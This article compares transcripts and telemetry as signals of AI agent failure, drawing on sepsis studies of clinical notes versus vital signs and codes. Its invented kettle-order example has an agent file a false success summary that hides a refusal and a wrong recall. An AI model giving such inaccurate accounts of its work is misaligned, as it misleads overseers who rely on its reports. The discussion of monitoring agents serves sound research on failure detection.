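# Do free-text logs predict AI agent failures better than structured telemetry? A comparison with clinical notes and coded records in sepsis

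## What is being compared when agent logs are set beside patient records?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling software tools and reading what they return. Agents sometimes fail, and their operators want a warning before a failure does damage. Each attempt leaves text and machine-recorded fields, such as timings and error flags, that operators can search for warning signs. Hospitals have long kept similar records, with free-text notes alongside measurements and codes, and researchers who build models to predict sepsis have often found that adding the notes improves the predictions. By analogy, the text of an agent's work might predict failure better than the structured fields do. Whether it does depends a good deal on what counts as "text" and "structure", and the hospital comparison is itself more complicated than "notes versus codes" suggests.

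### Sepsis and the patient record

*Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the international treatment guideline, defines sepsis as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection and estimates that it causes about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. The Global Sepsis Alliance's *New Global Estimates from The Lancet* (2025) gives far higher figures for 2021, with 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths. No single test is enough to diagnose sepsis, so clinicians weigh the history, the examination and the test results, and the guideline grades their suspicion as definite, probable, possible or unlikely sepsis. Research needs a more precise criterion, and many studies use the Sepsis-3 definition, which *Development Process of a Clinical Decision Support System for Empiric Antibiotic Therapies* describes as a rise of at least two points,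 following an infection, on a score that covers six organ systems.

The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* recommend antimicrobial drugs ideally within one hour of recognition when a patient has shock or probable sepsis. For possible sepsis without shock, they allow three hours, with rapid investigation in between. The panel rates the certainty of the evidence behind these deadlines as very low, mostly because nobody can ethically randomize patients to wait. *Sepsis Stewardship* recounts the classic observational result, Kumar's 2006 study of 2,154 patients with septic shock, in which each hour of delay was associated with an average 7.6% drop in survival. In a more recent cohort of 15,317 emergency patients, *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* reports mortality of 35.9% with antibiotics inside an hour and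 47.4% later. Much of that gap came from other differences between the patients, since after adjustment the early group's hazard of death was only about 6% lower. The risk rose more noticeably after three hours. Results from other studies are less consistent. Of the 42 articles in *Timing of antibiotic initiation in sepsis and neutropenic fever*, eight found a link with mortality only at particular time points or in particular groups of patients.

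So hours probably matter, though how much is unclear. Trial evidence also suggests that warning systems can help. Prescott and colleagues cite a randomized trial of 60,055 patients in which hospitals introduced electronic alerts along with staff education and feedback. Deaths in hospital within 90 days fell by about 15% in relative terms, although the trial did not isolate the effect of the alerts.

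*Sepsis prediction, early detection, and identification using clinical text for machine learning* (Yan, Gustad and Nytrø, 2021) sorts the contents of a hospital record by who writes them and how late they arrive. Nurses, doctors and specialists write clinical notes, which describe symptoms, suspicions, plans and care given. Progress notes enter the record about once per shift, some four to eight hours late, and a discharge summary appears when the patient leaves or days afterwards. Structured clinical data are measurements and fixed facts, such as pulse, blood pressure, temperature, laboratory values and age. Vital signs in intensive care can enter the record instantly, while laboratory results may take days. The coded record contains diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which doctors and professional coders assign days to months after the events, largely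 for billing.

Those codes miss many sepsis cases. In *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, the share of severe sepsis cases with the right code ranged from 10.7% to 58.5% across hospitals, with a median of 25.6%. The range was wider in the earlier studies reviewed in *Validity of administrative data in recording sepsis*, from 5.9% to 82.3%. The codes are also given to patients who don't have sepsis. By that review's median figure, only half the patients with a sepsis code had it.

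Comparing notes with codes is different from comparing notes with vital signs. Six hours into a hospital stay, nobody has assigned any codes, so a model that reads notes can't be compared with one that reads codes. Finding cases in the notes that billing codes miss is useful for counting sepsis, but it is little evidence that notes help predict it. Vital signs are a much harder comparison because they are available before the notes and reflect organ failure directly. Most prediction studies make this harder comparison. The nine that Yan and colleagues reviewed mostly combined text with vital signs and laboratory values. The studies that used ICD codes usually did so to decide which patients counted as septic. Three of the nine used codes that way, and a fourth used criteria that included them. Coding errors then become errors in the labels used to judge the predictions.

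### What an agent's run leaves behind

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. At each step the model produces text, which often includes a request to use a tool, for example to search a database, edit a file or issue a refund. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before continuing. The transcript is the full text of the run. It consists of narrative text, which is the agent's own explanations and reports, together with the tool calls and their results.

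Structured telemetry is the set of fields that machines record about the run. Much of its vocabulary comes from OpenTelemetry, an open framework for monitoring software of all kinds. The basic unit in OpenTelemetry's *Traces* is the span, a record of one operation. Each span has a name, a start and end time, an identifier, the identifier of the parent operation if there is one, and a list of attributes. Spans that share a trace identifier make up a trace, and the parent identifiers arrange them in a tree. A span also has a status. "Error" means something went wrong in the operation, such as a server returning an internal error. "Unset", the default, means the operation finished without an error, and "Ok" means a developer has explicitly marked it as successful. A tool can therefore do exactly what the agent requested, and its span can show no error, even when the request itself was a mistake.

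OpenTelemetry also publishes conventions for language models, with the status "Development". *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the span of a model call to include the type of operation and the provider, plus an error type if the call failed. The span should also include the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the reason the model stopped. The span of a tool call adds the tool's name. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines another span for invoking a whole agent, with the agent's name and version. Messages, tool arguments and tool results are all opt-in. By default, the software should not record instructions, inputs or outputs, because they are bulky and often sensitive. Teams that want them can attach them to the spans or store them elsewhere and keep a reference.

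Default telemetry contains no narrative, and its closest equivalent in a hospital is the bedside monitor. Although both are called codes, a status code is a different kind of record from a diagnosis code. The agent's counterpart of a diagnosis code would be a failure category that somebody assigns afterwards. *AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution* (Pei, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, proposes a list of such categories, including "ignored constraint" and "fabrication".

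### One failing run, recorded three ways

Agents often fail without crashing. Engineers who run them in production, writing for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) in August 2026, described agents that loop, waste tokens, or return plausible output that is subtly wrong. In an invented example of the last kind, a customer tells a shop's agent that two orders for the same kettle went through by mistake. The customer asks it to cancel the second and says the first has to arrive tomorrow.

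| Step | Transcript | Default telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent searches for the customer's orders. The result lists the newest first: A-131, placed 4 May, in preparation; A-118, placed 2 May, out for delivery. | `find_orders`, 0.2 s, Unset |
| 2 | The agent writes that the second order is A-118 and that it will cancel this one. | model call, 1,900 tokens in, 140 out |
| 3 | The agent tries to cancel A-118. The shop's system refuses, because the parcel is out for delivery. | `cancel_order`, 0.3 s, Error, type 409 |
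| 4 | The agent asks the carrier to recall A-118. The carrier confirms. | `recall_parcel`, 1.1 s, Unset |
| 5 | The agent refunds £40. The payment system confirms. | `issue_refund`, 0.4 s, Unset |
| 6 | The agent tells the customer that the duplicate is cancelled and the other kettle is on its way. | model call, 2,600 tokens in, 60 out |

(The table leaves out the other model calls.) The agent also files a summary: "Cancelled the customer's duplicate kettle order and refunded £40. No further action needed."

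The agent has taken "second" to mean second in the list, and has called back the kettle that the customer wanted. The transcript contains both the mistake, at step 2, and the dates that reveal it, at step 1. But the mistake is a single reasonable-looking sentence, and a reader has to check it against the list to notice it. The transcript has no timings, token counts, or information about the world beyond what the tools returned. The agent's stated reason is also not a reliable guide to how the model arrived at its choice. Pei's draft would require such text to be labelled as self-reported, and would forbid treating it as an authoritative account of the model's computation.

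The telemetry records the refused cancellation and the unusual recall, in sequence and to the tenth of a second, but it omits the order numbers, so cancelling the right order looks the same as cancelling the wrong one. The refusal is a weak hint of failure, since plenty of successful runs also hit an error and recover. It was also a matter of luck, because if A-118 had still been in the warehouse, the cancellation would have gone through without a recall, and the trace would have matched that of a successful run except for trivial differences in timing.

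The summary omits the order numbers, the refusal and the recall, and replaces them with a false statement. Such a claim is called a false success when the state of the system contradicts it. An outside observer with the transcript might have reported that the agent recalled a parcel due the next day, but might also have repeated the agent's version.

### Forecasting, detecting and locating a failure

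Forecasting a failure means warning of it before the outcome is settled. In the kettle run, the outcome is settled at step 4, when the carrier turns the parcel round and the customer can no longer have a kettle tomorrow. An alarm at the step 3 refusal would come in time. From step 4 on, a monitor can only detect that the run has failed, which may still be worth doing because someone could send another kettle by courier. Origin localization means identifying step 2 as the point where the failure began.

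Pei insists on separating early detection from the search for causes, because an anomalous event may not be a causal one. In the draft's terms, step 2 is the root-cause event, step 3 is an exposure event (it makes a hidden defect visible) and step 4 is the terminal event. A monitor that reacts to error flags would work well here as a warning system but would identify the wrong step as the cause. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) uses the same separation in a benchmark that tests language models on simulated runs with a planted fault. It scores whether a model detects that a fault occurred separately from whether it identifies the event that introduced the fault.

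The sepsis literature covers only part of this range. Of the nine studies that Yan and colleagues reviewed, two identified infections, six aimed to detect sepsis or its severe forms early, and one both identified sepsis at the time of a consultation and predicted it up to 48 hours ahead. The medical counterpart of a failure's origin would be the source of the infection, such as an abscess. The 2026 guideline recommends that doctors look for this source quickly and treat it, ideally within six hours of diagnosis. None of the nine studies was designed to find it, so the hospital results are no guide to whether text helps locate where an agent's failure began.

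### Four things that "text versus structure" can mix up

A monitor that reads transcripts and one that reads telemetry may differ in several ways besides the narrative, so if the first predicts failure better, the narrative may not be the reason.

The free-text logs and the telemetry may have contained different information. In the kettle run, for example, a team that switches on the opt-in fields for tool arguments and results gets the order number "A-118" and the dated list into its telemetry without any of the agent's prose. Some of the apparent advantage of text could then disappear. Zhu and Pu control for this by rendering each run in six views, from the full trace down to only event types, statuses and links, while keeping the run and the correct answer the same.

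A log's format is separate from its content, so narrative can be stored as structured data. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes logging software that stores an agent's plans, reasoning excerpts and reflections as machine-readable records, under the same schema as its method calls and their durations. Structured data can also be written as prose, but a sentence such as "the cancellation failed with error 409 after 0.3 seconds" adds no information to the fields it came from.

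Agent transcripts and clinical notes also differ in who writes them. A nurse or doctor writes clinical notes about someone else, while a transcript combines the agent's account of its own work with output from other systems. The agent wrote the sentence at step 2, but the refusal at step 3 came from the shop's system, whose output didn't depend on how the run looked. Pei's draft proposes to label every piece of evidence as observed, self-reported or derived. An experiment could use those labels to test whether a transcript's predictive power comes from the agent's words or from the tool results.

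The last difference is what reads the record, which may be a trained classifier or an LLM judge. A classifier learns from past runs with known outcomes which features tend to go with failure, and it needs text converted to numbers first. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to read the record and judge whether the run is failing. It can work without labelled runs, and it can in principle compare step 2 with step 1. If it is given a column of durations, however, it has little basis for judging what is normal for this agent, which a classifier would have learned. An experiment that compares an LLM judge reading transcripts with a classifier using action counts changes the information, format, authorship and reader all at once, so if the judge does better, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

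### How to score a warning

In a hypothetical example, a monitor uses telemetry to give each of eight runs a risk score. Three of the runs failed (F) and five succeeded (S). Ranked from highest to lowest risk, the runs are F S F S S F S S.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the monitor ranks a random failure above a random success. Three failures and five successes make 15 pairs. If the top failure outranks all five successes, the next outranks four and the last outranks two, the AUROC is 11/15, or 0.73. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A yes-or-no flag also has an AUROC, with ties counting half. In *Performance of bedside tools for predicting infection-related mortality*, 27 of 347 hospital admissions with sepsis carried a sepsis code (7.8%), and 596 of the 611 without sepsis carried none (97.5%). The AUROC of such a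 flag is the average of those two percentages, here 0.53, which is barely better than guessing. An agent monitor tested on many different tasks can also get a high AUROC by spotting hard tasks rather than failing runs.

AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) summarizes a monitor's precision across levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged runs that failed, and recall is the share of failures that the monitor flagged. In the list, precision is 1/1 at the first failure, 2/3 at the second and 3/6 at the third. The average of these, 0.72, is the usual estimate of the AUPRC. Its chance level is the share of runs that failed, here 3/8 or 0.38, so the AUPRC is sensitive to how rare failures are. If each success is replaced by ten, making 50 successes, the AUROC stays at 0.73 while the AUPRC falls to 0.42, against a chance level of 0.06. In Yan and colleagues' review, sepsis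 made up 2% of emergency visits in one dataset, and suspected infection made up 14% in another. An AUPRC of 0.3 would be fifteen times the chance level in the first dataset and about twice the chance level in the second.

Operators mostly care about how many failures they catch for a tolerable number of false alarms. A false-positive budget fixes the share of successful runs that a monitor may flag wrongly. A budget of 20% allows one false alarm among the five successes, so the monitor can flag the top three runs on the list and catch two of the three failures, a recall of 67%. With a budget of zero, it catches one. Even a modest budget can allow many false alarms at scale. If 50 of 1,000 daily runs fail, a monitor with 60% recall at a 10% budget raises 30 true alarms and 95 false ones.

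Incremental value is the improvement in prediction from adding a data source to those a predictor already uses. Suppose the monitor now reads the transcripts too, and the order becomes F F S F S S S S. The AUROC rises to 14/15, or 0.93, so the text has added 0.20. The same text would have added nothing if the telemetry had already produced this better ranking. The gain also doesn't show that text is the better predictor. Text alone might have scored 0.70, below the telemetry's 0.73, and still have helped by catching failures that the telemetry missed. The sepsis review's main finding is about incremental value. It found that notes and structured data together predict better than structured data alone, which doesn't establish which of the two predicts better by itself.

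## How much do clinical notes add to sepsis prediction?

Adding clinical notes to a sepsis model raises its AUROC by between zero and almost 0.2. The gain tends to be large when the model otherwise has little data, such as one set of vital signs taken on arrival at the hospital, and small when it already has a full set of recent measurements. Some prominent results don't measure the gain, because the researchers published no score for the same model without the notes.

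Yan and colleagues concluded that notes usually help, but they did not average the gains in the nine studies they reviewed because the studies measured such different things. To define sepsis, the studies variously used diagnosis codes, nursing notes that mentioned antibiotics, a hospital group's own definition of severe sepsis, and several versions of Sepsis-3. Even similar definitions can pick out different patients. Two of the studies below use MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records, and both apply a version of Sepsis-3. After their different exclusions, one has 2,805 septic patients among 40,175 and the other has 1,991 among 49,168. The nine studies are also not fully independent, because six draw their patients from the same Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center.

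### A few words at triage

The largest gain in the review comes from a 2017 study of 230,936 visits to that hospital's emergency department. Its models used only what a triage nurse records when a patient arrives. With ten structured fields (age, sex, urgency, pain score and six vital signs), the AUROC was 0.67. Adding the chief complaint, a few words on why the patient has come, raised it to 0.83. The nurse's free-text assessment brought it to 0.86.

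The target, however, was any infection-related diagnosis code from the emergency visit, which 14% of patients received. Most infections never become sepsis, so predicting these codes is a different and easier task than predicting organ failure. The most predictive terms included "cellulitis", "sore throat" and "abscess" for infection, and "motor vehicle crash" and "laceration" against it. A patient's reason for coming to hospital is much more informative about infection than blood pressure on arrival. The baseline was also a little weaker than it had to be. A random forest, which can pick up non-linear patterns such as a temperature that is either too high or too low, scored 0.70 with the same ten fields and 0.87 with the text added, so the gain was still 0.17.

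In *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* (2024), Brann, Sterling and colleagues predicted sepsis itself, which they defined as presumed severe infection with acute organ dysfunction at any time during the visit or hospital stay. They used 1,059,386 visits to four emergency departments, about 3.3% of them with sepsis. Their model combined age, sex and vital signs with the triage note, which is typically one to three sentences long. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 at triage, and a second model with laboratory results reached 0.97 twelve hours after arrival. At the chosen threshold, the triage model caught 87% of the sepsis cases, and 18% of its alarms were correct. It flagged 1,635 of the 2,150 septic patients for whom staff had not started sepsis screening within half an hour.

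These are high scores for a model that runs before any blood test, but the published results don't include a score for the model without the notes. The researchers, who all work for a company that develops such software, do report that features derived from the notes ranked among the most important. That ranking is hard to interpret because they added text to each note saying whether the patient's vital signs were high or low before converting it to numbers. Some of what the model learned from the notes may therefore have been the vital signs.

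### A few hundredths in intensive care

Intensive care produces much more structured data to compare notes against, because patients are attached to monitors and have frequent blood tests. *Contextual Embeddings from Clinical Notes Improves Prediction of Sepsis* (Amrollahi, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2021) tested notes and measurements separately and together on the 40,175 MIMIC-III patients. ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on medical text, converted nurses' and doctors' notes to numbers, which a neural network used to update each patient's risk every hour. Notes alone gave an AUROC of 0.74, 40 structured variables gave 0.81, and the two together gave 0.84.

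Notes alone predicted sepsis clearly less well than structured data, but adding them to the structured data improved prediction. The practical gain was modest. With the threshold set to catch 85% of sepsis cases, the share of non-septic cases wrongly flagged fell from 37% to 33%. When Amrollahi and colleagues replaced ClinicalBERT with weighted counts of medical terms, the AUROC was only 0.82 and the false-alarm rate did not improve.

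*Improving Early Sepsis Prediction with Multi Modal Learning* (Qin, Madan and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the benefit of notes depends on how they are encoded. The baseline model predicted sepsis up to six hours ahead from nine measurements, including heart rate, blood pressure and temperature, along with their recent trends. Its AUROC was 0.864. The same notes were then added in seven encodings. Three of these left the AUROC within about 0.002 of the baseline, less than the variation between training runs. Word counts raised it to 0.872. The best method, which first trained ClinicalBERT on the sepsis task separately for each type of note, reached 0.893. It also identified 84% of septic patients at least three hours ahead, up from 79%, and wrongly flagged 23% of patients without sepsis, down from 28%.

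If Qin and colleagues had stopped after their first few encodings, they could have reported that notes add nothing to vital signs. But such a null result may only mean that the model failed to extract useful information from the notes. The gain of 0.03 is likewise a lower bound on how much the notes could improve prediction, at least for these patients and this target, because a better model might have extracted more.

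The review also includes Liu's 2019 MIMIC-III study of septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. Notes produced a larger gain in this study, raising the score of a model based on decision trees from 0.85 to 0.91 when predicting shock six to seven hours ahead.

### Twelve hours ahead in Singapore

Goh, Wang and colleagues (2021) make the most striking claim for the value of notes in *Artificial intelligence in sepsis early prediction and diagnosis using unstructured data*. They studied 5,317 patients at a government hospital in Singapore and built an algorithm called SERA, which runs each time a doctor writes a note. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, reduces the note to scores on 100 topics. SERA combines these scores with the latest vital signs, test results and treatments. It first classifies whether the patient has sepsis now and, if not, estimates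 the risk over the next 4, 6, 12, 24 and 48 hours. Twelve hours before onset, it had an AUROC of 0.94, with sensitivity and specificity both 0.87.

Without the text, SERA's AUROC at 12 hours ahead fell from 0.94 to 0.79, a drop of 0.15. The drop was 0.12 at 24 hours and 0.10 at 48 hours. Close to onset, the advantage of including notes disappeared. Goh and colleagues describe the improvement up to six hours ahead as marginal, and in the figures that Yan and colleagues tabulate for four hours ahead, the model without text is slightly better, at 0.93 against 0.92. The Singapore team's explanation is that shortly before onset the illness already appears in measurements such as falling blood pressure, whereas a day earlier a doctor may have noticed signs that are not yet measurable.

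That is plausible, and it would make notes most valuable when a warning is most useful. However, the test sample contained only 87 septic patients. Patients counted as septic if they had a sepsis code and entered intensive care, and onset was defined as the time of that admission. "Twelve hours before onset" therefore means twelve hours before a transfer to intensive care. By then, some patients may already have met the Sepsis-3 criteria on the ward, and doctors may already have been writing about the illness or the planned transfer.

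The headline scores also come from data that the researchers had balanced to contain equal numbers of septic and non-septic notes. Without balancing, only 0.8% of the notes precede sepsis by twelve hours. The AUROC at that interval stays the same, but precision drops from 87% to 4%, or about 24 false alarms for every true one.

Goh and colleagues then compared SERA with the hospital's doctors. Two days before onset, SERA flagged 78% of the cases that became sepsis, and the doctors flagged 53%. Four hours before onset, the figures were 86% and 65%. The doctors also had more false positives (27% to 34%, compared with 13% to 23% for SERA). However, the researchers didn't ask the doctors for predictions. They inferred that a doctor suspected sepsis if the doctor ordered both a culture and a lactate test. A doctor who was worried but ordered only one test counted as having missed the case, and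 one who ordered both to rule sepsis out counted as raising a false alarm. SERA also used the doctors' own notes as input. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that test orders are a poor signal of sepsis than that SERA predicts sepsis better than doctors do.

Yan and colleagues generalize from their review that text predicts sepsis 12 to 48 hours ahead and structured data predict it closer to onset. This conclusion is based mainly on the Singapore study. The only other study in the review that compares the two that early is Culliton's from 2017, which covered inpatients in Springfield, Massachusetts. Adding notes raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85 a day before severe sepsis, a third of the largest gain in Singapore.

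### COMPOSER-LLM: reading the notes only when in doubt

The models discussed so far read every note. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more selective system, COMPOSER-LLM, used at two emergency departments in San Diego. COMPOSER-LLM adds a language model to COMPOSER, an existing predictor that uses only structured data.

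1. Every hour, COMPOSER uses laboratory values, vital signs, age, sex, existing illnesses and medications to score the patient's risk of sepsis in the next four hours.
2. If the score is above 0.75, the system raises an alert whatever the notes contain. If it is below 0.5, there is no alert.
3. For scores in between, the system cuts all notes since admission into overlapping pieces. It then goes through a list of about fifty signs, such as fever, low urine output or exposure to allergens, and retrieves the five most relevant pieces for each. Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, judges from these whether the sign is present. It does so three times and the majority counts.
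4. A calculator uses the signs to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, including heart failure and pulmonary embolism.
5. The system raises an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five conditions and the language model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection in the notes.

The ranking in step 4 uses Bayes' rule. The probability of a disease given the signs is proportional to

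P(disease) × P(sign 1 | disease) × P(sign 2 | disease) × …

If fever were four times as common in severe sepsis as in heart failure, finding a fever would quadruple the odds of severe sepsis relative to heart failure. Multiplying the terms for different signs assumes that the signs are independent within each disease, which is a simplification because fever and a fast pulse often occur together.

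There were two reasons to read notes only for the middle scores. First, another source could help most there, because the structured data could add little more. COMPOSER originally raised an alert at 0.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches more patients but adds many false alarms, and within the middle band a higher score hardly improved the odds that an alarm was right. Second, it kept costs down, because the hospital needed the language model only about ten times a day and could switch off its processors in between.

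On patients from late 2023, the results depended heavily on what the researchers had the language model do:

| System | Septic patients caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER without notes | 72.9% | 22.6% |
| Language model decides directly whether the patient has sepsis | 34.4% | 35.1% |
| Language model extracts signs of sepsis only | 72.1% | 31.9% |
| Language model extracts signs and the calculator ranks 19 conditions | 72.1% | 52.9% |

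The notes helped the system rule out sepsis in patients who had something else, but did not help it find more septic patients. In a 20-bed unit, the reported false alarms fell from about three every four hours to one every six hours. When the language model had to make the diagnosis itself, the system missed most of the septic patients, even with the same notes.

The jump to 52.9% probably overstates the gain. The paper counted an alert as true if severe sepsis was anywhere in the top five for a septic patient, but as false only if it was ranked first for a patient without sepsis. Since any place in the top five can trigger an alert, a nurse could receive a false alarm that was not counted. The version that extracts only signs of sepsis has no ranking, so it could not have benefited from this rule, but it still improved precision by nine points.

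Shashikumar and colleagues began running the system in real time in May 2024 and analysed the first six weeks. Of 754 visits, 139 involved sepsis. COMPOSER-LLM caught 70.8% of these, the same share as COMPOSER alone, but its reported precision was 58.2%, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone. These results were close to the earlier ones, which matters because live notes are often unfinished when the model runs. The system ran in silent mode, so no nurse or doctor saw its alerts, and the trial could not show whether the alerts would change treatment or save lives. The sample included only patients with at least one COMPOSER score above 0.5, so the percentages do not describe emergency patients in general.

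Two doctors on the research team reviewed 50 of the false positives and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alarm went off. The team takes this as a sign that many of the false alarms would have been useful, but a high share was to be expected, because for middle scores one condition for raising the alarm was a suspicion of bacterial infection in the notes. The results for patients whose doctors had already ordered blood cultures and antibiotics are more informative. In this group, adding the notes raised precision from 55.4% to 80.1%. The asymmetric counting may have helped here too, but the notes seem to have contributed more than the fact that someone suspected an infection.

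### Why 73% of the predictors is not 73% of the prediction

*Hospital-Wide Sepsis Detection* (Borges-Sa, Giglio and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,829 candidate variables and kept 230, of which 168, or 73%, were terms extracted from free text in Spanish and Catalan. This is the figure that makes notes look most important. The data cover 218,715 episodes of care at a hospital in Mallorca between 2014 and 2018. A specialist sepsis unit confirmed 11,864 cases as they occurred, which gives much better labels than billing codes would. The model used data from the 48 hours before each confirmed case and from the first 48 hours of each non-septic episode. The final model, BiAlert Sepsis, had an AUROC of 0.95.

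Notes supplied 73% of the variables, but that share depends on how finely the information is divided. A note can yield "fever", "chills" and "shivering" as three yes-or-no predictors, while a thermometer yields one number that may be more predictive than all three together. Many terms from the notes may also repeat information already in the measurements. The published figures are compatible with the notes adding 0.01, if the 62 structured variables alone would have reached 0.94, or adding 0.15, if those variables would have reached only 0.80.

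Borges-Sa and colleagues listed the effect of text on accuracy among their secondary endpoints, but every machine-learning model in their results had access to the text variables. They compared these models with fixed clinical rules, which use a handful of values such as temperature, pulse and white cell count. The best of these rules scored 0.90. The improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore combines the effect of the notes with that of many more laboratory values and a more flexible method. Isolating the effect of the notes would require training the same kind of model without them.

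The selection offers some evidence in favour of the notes. It kept about 21% of the text candidates and 3% of the structured ones, so the text clearly contained terms related to sepsis. But the structured candidates included 1,326 laboratory variables, many of them presumably tests that few patients ever have, so the 3% is weaker evidence against the structured data than it looks.

The reported 39.6% reduction in false alarms relative to the best rule also needs care because sepsis was apparently more common in the test set than in the hospital. Based on the paper's percentages of true and false results, 20% of test episodes were septic, but the paper gives a rate of 5.4% for the hospital. At 5.4%, a model with the reported sensitivity of 93% and specificity of 84% would be right in about a quarter of its alarms, compared with 59% in the test set.

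### Present illness and distant death

*From Sentiment to Signal* (Martin-Loeches and Cai, 2026) argues that text is good for identifying a patient's current state but poor for predicting death weeks later. Its main evidence for the second claim is research on the tone of clinical notes. In a study of 27,477 intensive care patients, those with more positive nursing notes were less likely to die within 30 days. But adding tone to a model based on a standard severity score raised the AUROC only from 0.8092 to 0.8189. Another study, with 793,725 notes, tested six measures of tone, and none improved the early prediction of death in hospital.

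Martin-Loeches and Cai base the first half of their contrast on the Mallorca study, which Martin-Loeches co-authored. They describe free text as "the majority of the signal" in that model, but this treats the share of predictors that came from text as if it measured how much text improved the predictions. The studies they contrast also differ in how they used the notes, as well as in what they predicted. The mortality studies reduced the notes to a measure of tone, while the Mallorca model used 168 specific terms. Qin's experiments showed how much such a choice can affect results even when the prediction target stays the same.

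Some of the other studies they cite complicate the theory. In a group of 303 critically ill patients, adding doctors' and nurses' own predictions to objective clinical data improved the prediction of death within six months. Clinicians evidently know something about distant outcomes that isn't in the measurements, and a score for tone may fail to capture it. The Singapore results also fit the theory poorly, because the notes helped more at 12 to 48 hours than at four. Research on hospital wards supports the theory better. There, adding indicators of nurses' worry to an early warning score for deterioration raised its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91. That is a sizeable gain over a good baseline, though it is evidence more about nurses' concern than about what a program can extract from their notes.

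Martin-Loeches and Cai propose to stop predicting death from notes and to look for disagreement between the notes and the measurements. One calibrated model would estimate the risk of deterioration over the next few hours from structured data, and another would estimate the same risk from text. The score is the difference between the two on the log-odds scale:

D = logit(risk from measurements) − logit(risk from notes)

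If the measurements imply a 50% risk and the notes imply 10%, D is about 2.2, and someone should check the patient again. D is negative when the notes imply a higher risk than the measurements do. The proposal is untested.

### The gain by baseline and target

The table lists the comparisons in order of how well the structured data did alone. It omits COMPOSER-LLM, which has no reported AUROC, and the studies from Mallorca and the four emergency departments, which have no score without notes. Scores are not comparable between studies because patients, definitions and lead times differ, but each gain is measured within one study.

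Notes added at least 0.10 when the structured model scored below 0.80, and at most 0.06 when it scored 0.80 or more. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since a model at 0.93 can gain at most 0.07. That can't be the whole explanation, because the intensive care model started at 0.81 and gained only 0.03. Three of the four large gains also come from the same small set of septic patients in Singapore. What the model predicts seems to matter too. The largest gain was for infection, which patients often describe when they arrive. Among the models that scored around 0.80 without notes, the one for death within 30 days gained least.

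| Study | Target | Structured data | AUROC without notes | AUROC with notes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston triage study, 2017 | Infection, at triage | Vital signs, age, sex, urgency, pain | 0.67 | 0.86 | +0.19 |
| Goh and colleagues | Sepsis, 48 hours ahead | Vital signs, tests, treatments | 0.77 | 0.87 | +0.10 |
| Goh and colleagues | Sepsis, 24 hours ahead | Same | 0.78 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
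| Goh and colleagues | Sepsis, 12 hours ahead | Same | 0.79 | 0.94 | +0.15 |
| Culliton, 2017 | Severe sepsis, 24 hours ahead | Vital signs and codes | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| Amrollahi and colleagues | Sepsis, 4 hours ahead | 40 vital signs, laboratory values and other variables | 0.81 | 0.84 | +0.03 |
| Tone of nursing notes, cited by Martin-Loeches and Cai | Death within 30 days | Severity score | 0.81 | 0.82 | +0.01 |
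| Liu, 2019 | Septic shock, 6 to 7 hours ahead | Vital signs, laboratory values, medications | 0.85 | 0.91 | +0.06 |
| Qin and colleagues | Sepsis, 0 to 6 hours ahead | Nine measurements and their trends | 0.86 | 0.89 | +0.03 |
| Goh and colleagues | Sepsis, 4 hours ahead | Vital signs, tests, treatments | 0.93 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

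## Why do notes carry extra signal, and how much of it is the clinician's own suspicion?

Notes can improve a prediction because of what they say about the patient, or because they record what somebody already thinks is wrong. Most contain some of both. A triage nurse might write this about a 70-year-old man:

"Cut his hand gardening on Sunday, wife says he was shaking in bed last night. Hot to touch, hardly passing urine. Concern for sepsis, cultures sent."

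### Facts without a field, early facts and judgments

A typical table of vital signs and laboratory values has no field for the gardening cut or the shaking. Martin-Loeches and Cai give other bedside examples, such as how hard a patient is working to breathe and how the skin looks. Facts like these probably explain much of the large gain at triage, where the reason for the visit was more informative than blood pressure. Some of them do have fields elsewhere in the record, though. Nurses record many assessments in standardized codes, which researchers frequently leave out of their structured datasets, so the notes appear to add information that a fuller dataset would have contained.

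The note "hot to touch, hardly passing urine" describes the man's condition before anyone has measured it. Someone will later take his temperature, and a blood test for creatinine will show whether his kidneys are failing, although creatinine can lag the actual decline by hours or days. Notes can also be out of date, because doctors copy text from earlier ones. In one hospital audit that Martin-Loeches and Cai cite, 92.7% of junior doctors' progress notes contained copied text, and 58% of the copied notes contained errors. Clinicians also type measurements into their notes, so a model may simply be using a lactate value that is already in the laboratory results. Martin-Loeches and Cai want researchers to mask such numbers before they train a model on the text.

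The note "Concern for sepsis, cultures sent" records a nurse's conclusion and the action someone took on it, but no symptom or measurement. Such conclusions can be useful, and on hospital wards nurses' worry alone predicts deterioration with an AUROC of 0.81. Unlike an agent describing its own run, a nurse is a trained observer of someone else. But if a model has mainly learned that patients with cultures sent tend to have sepsis, the doctor who ordered the cultures learns nothing new from its alarm.

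The words that models rely on suggest that some of the signal in notes is the clinician's own suspicion. According to Yan and colleagues' review, the most predictive terms in Liu's study of septic shock included "sepsis", "shock" and "vasopressin", a drug doctors give to raise blood pressure in shock. One predictive topic in the Boston triage study combined "infection" with "antibiotics", "treated", "started" and "yesterday".

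### Why checking timestamps is not enough

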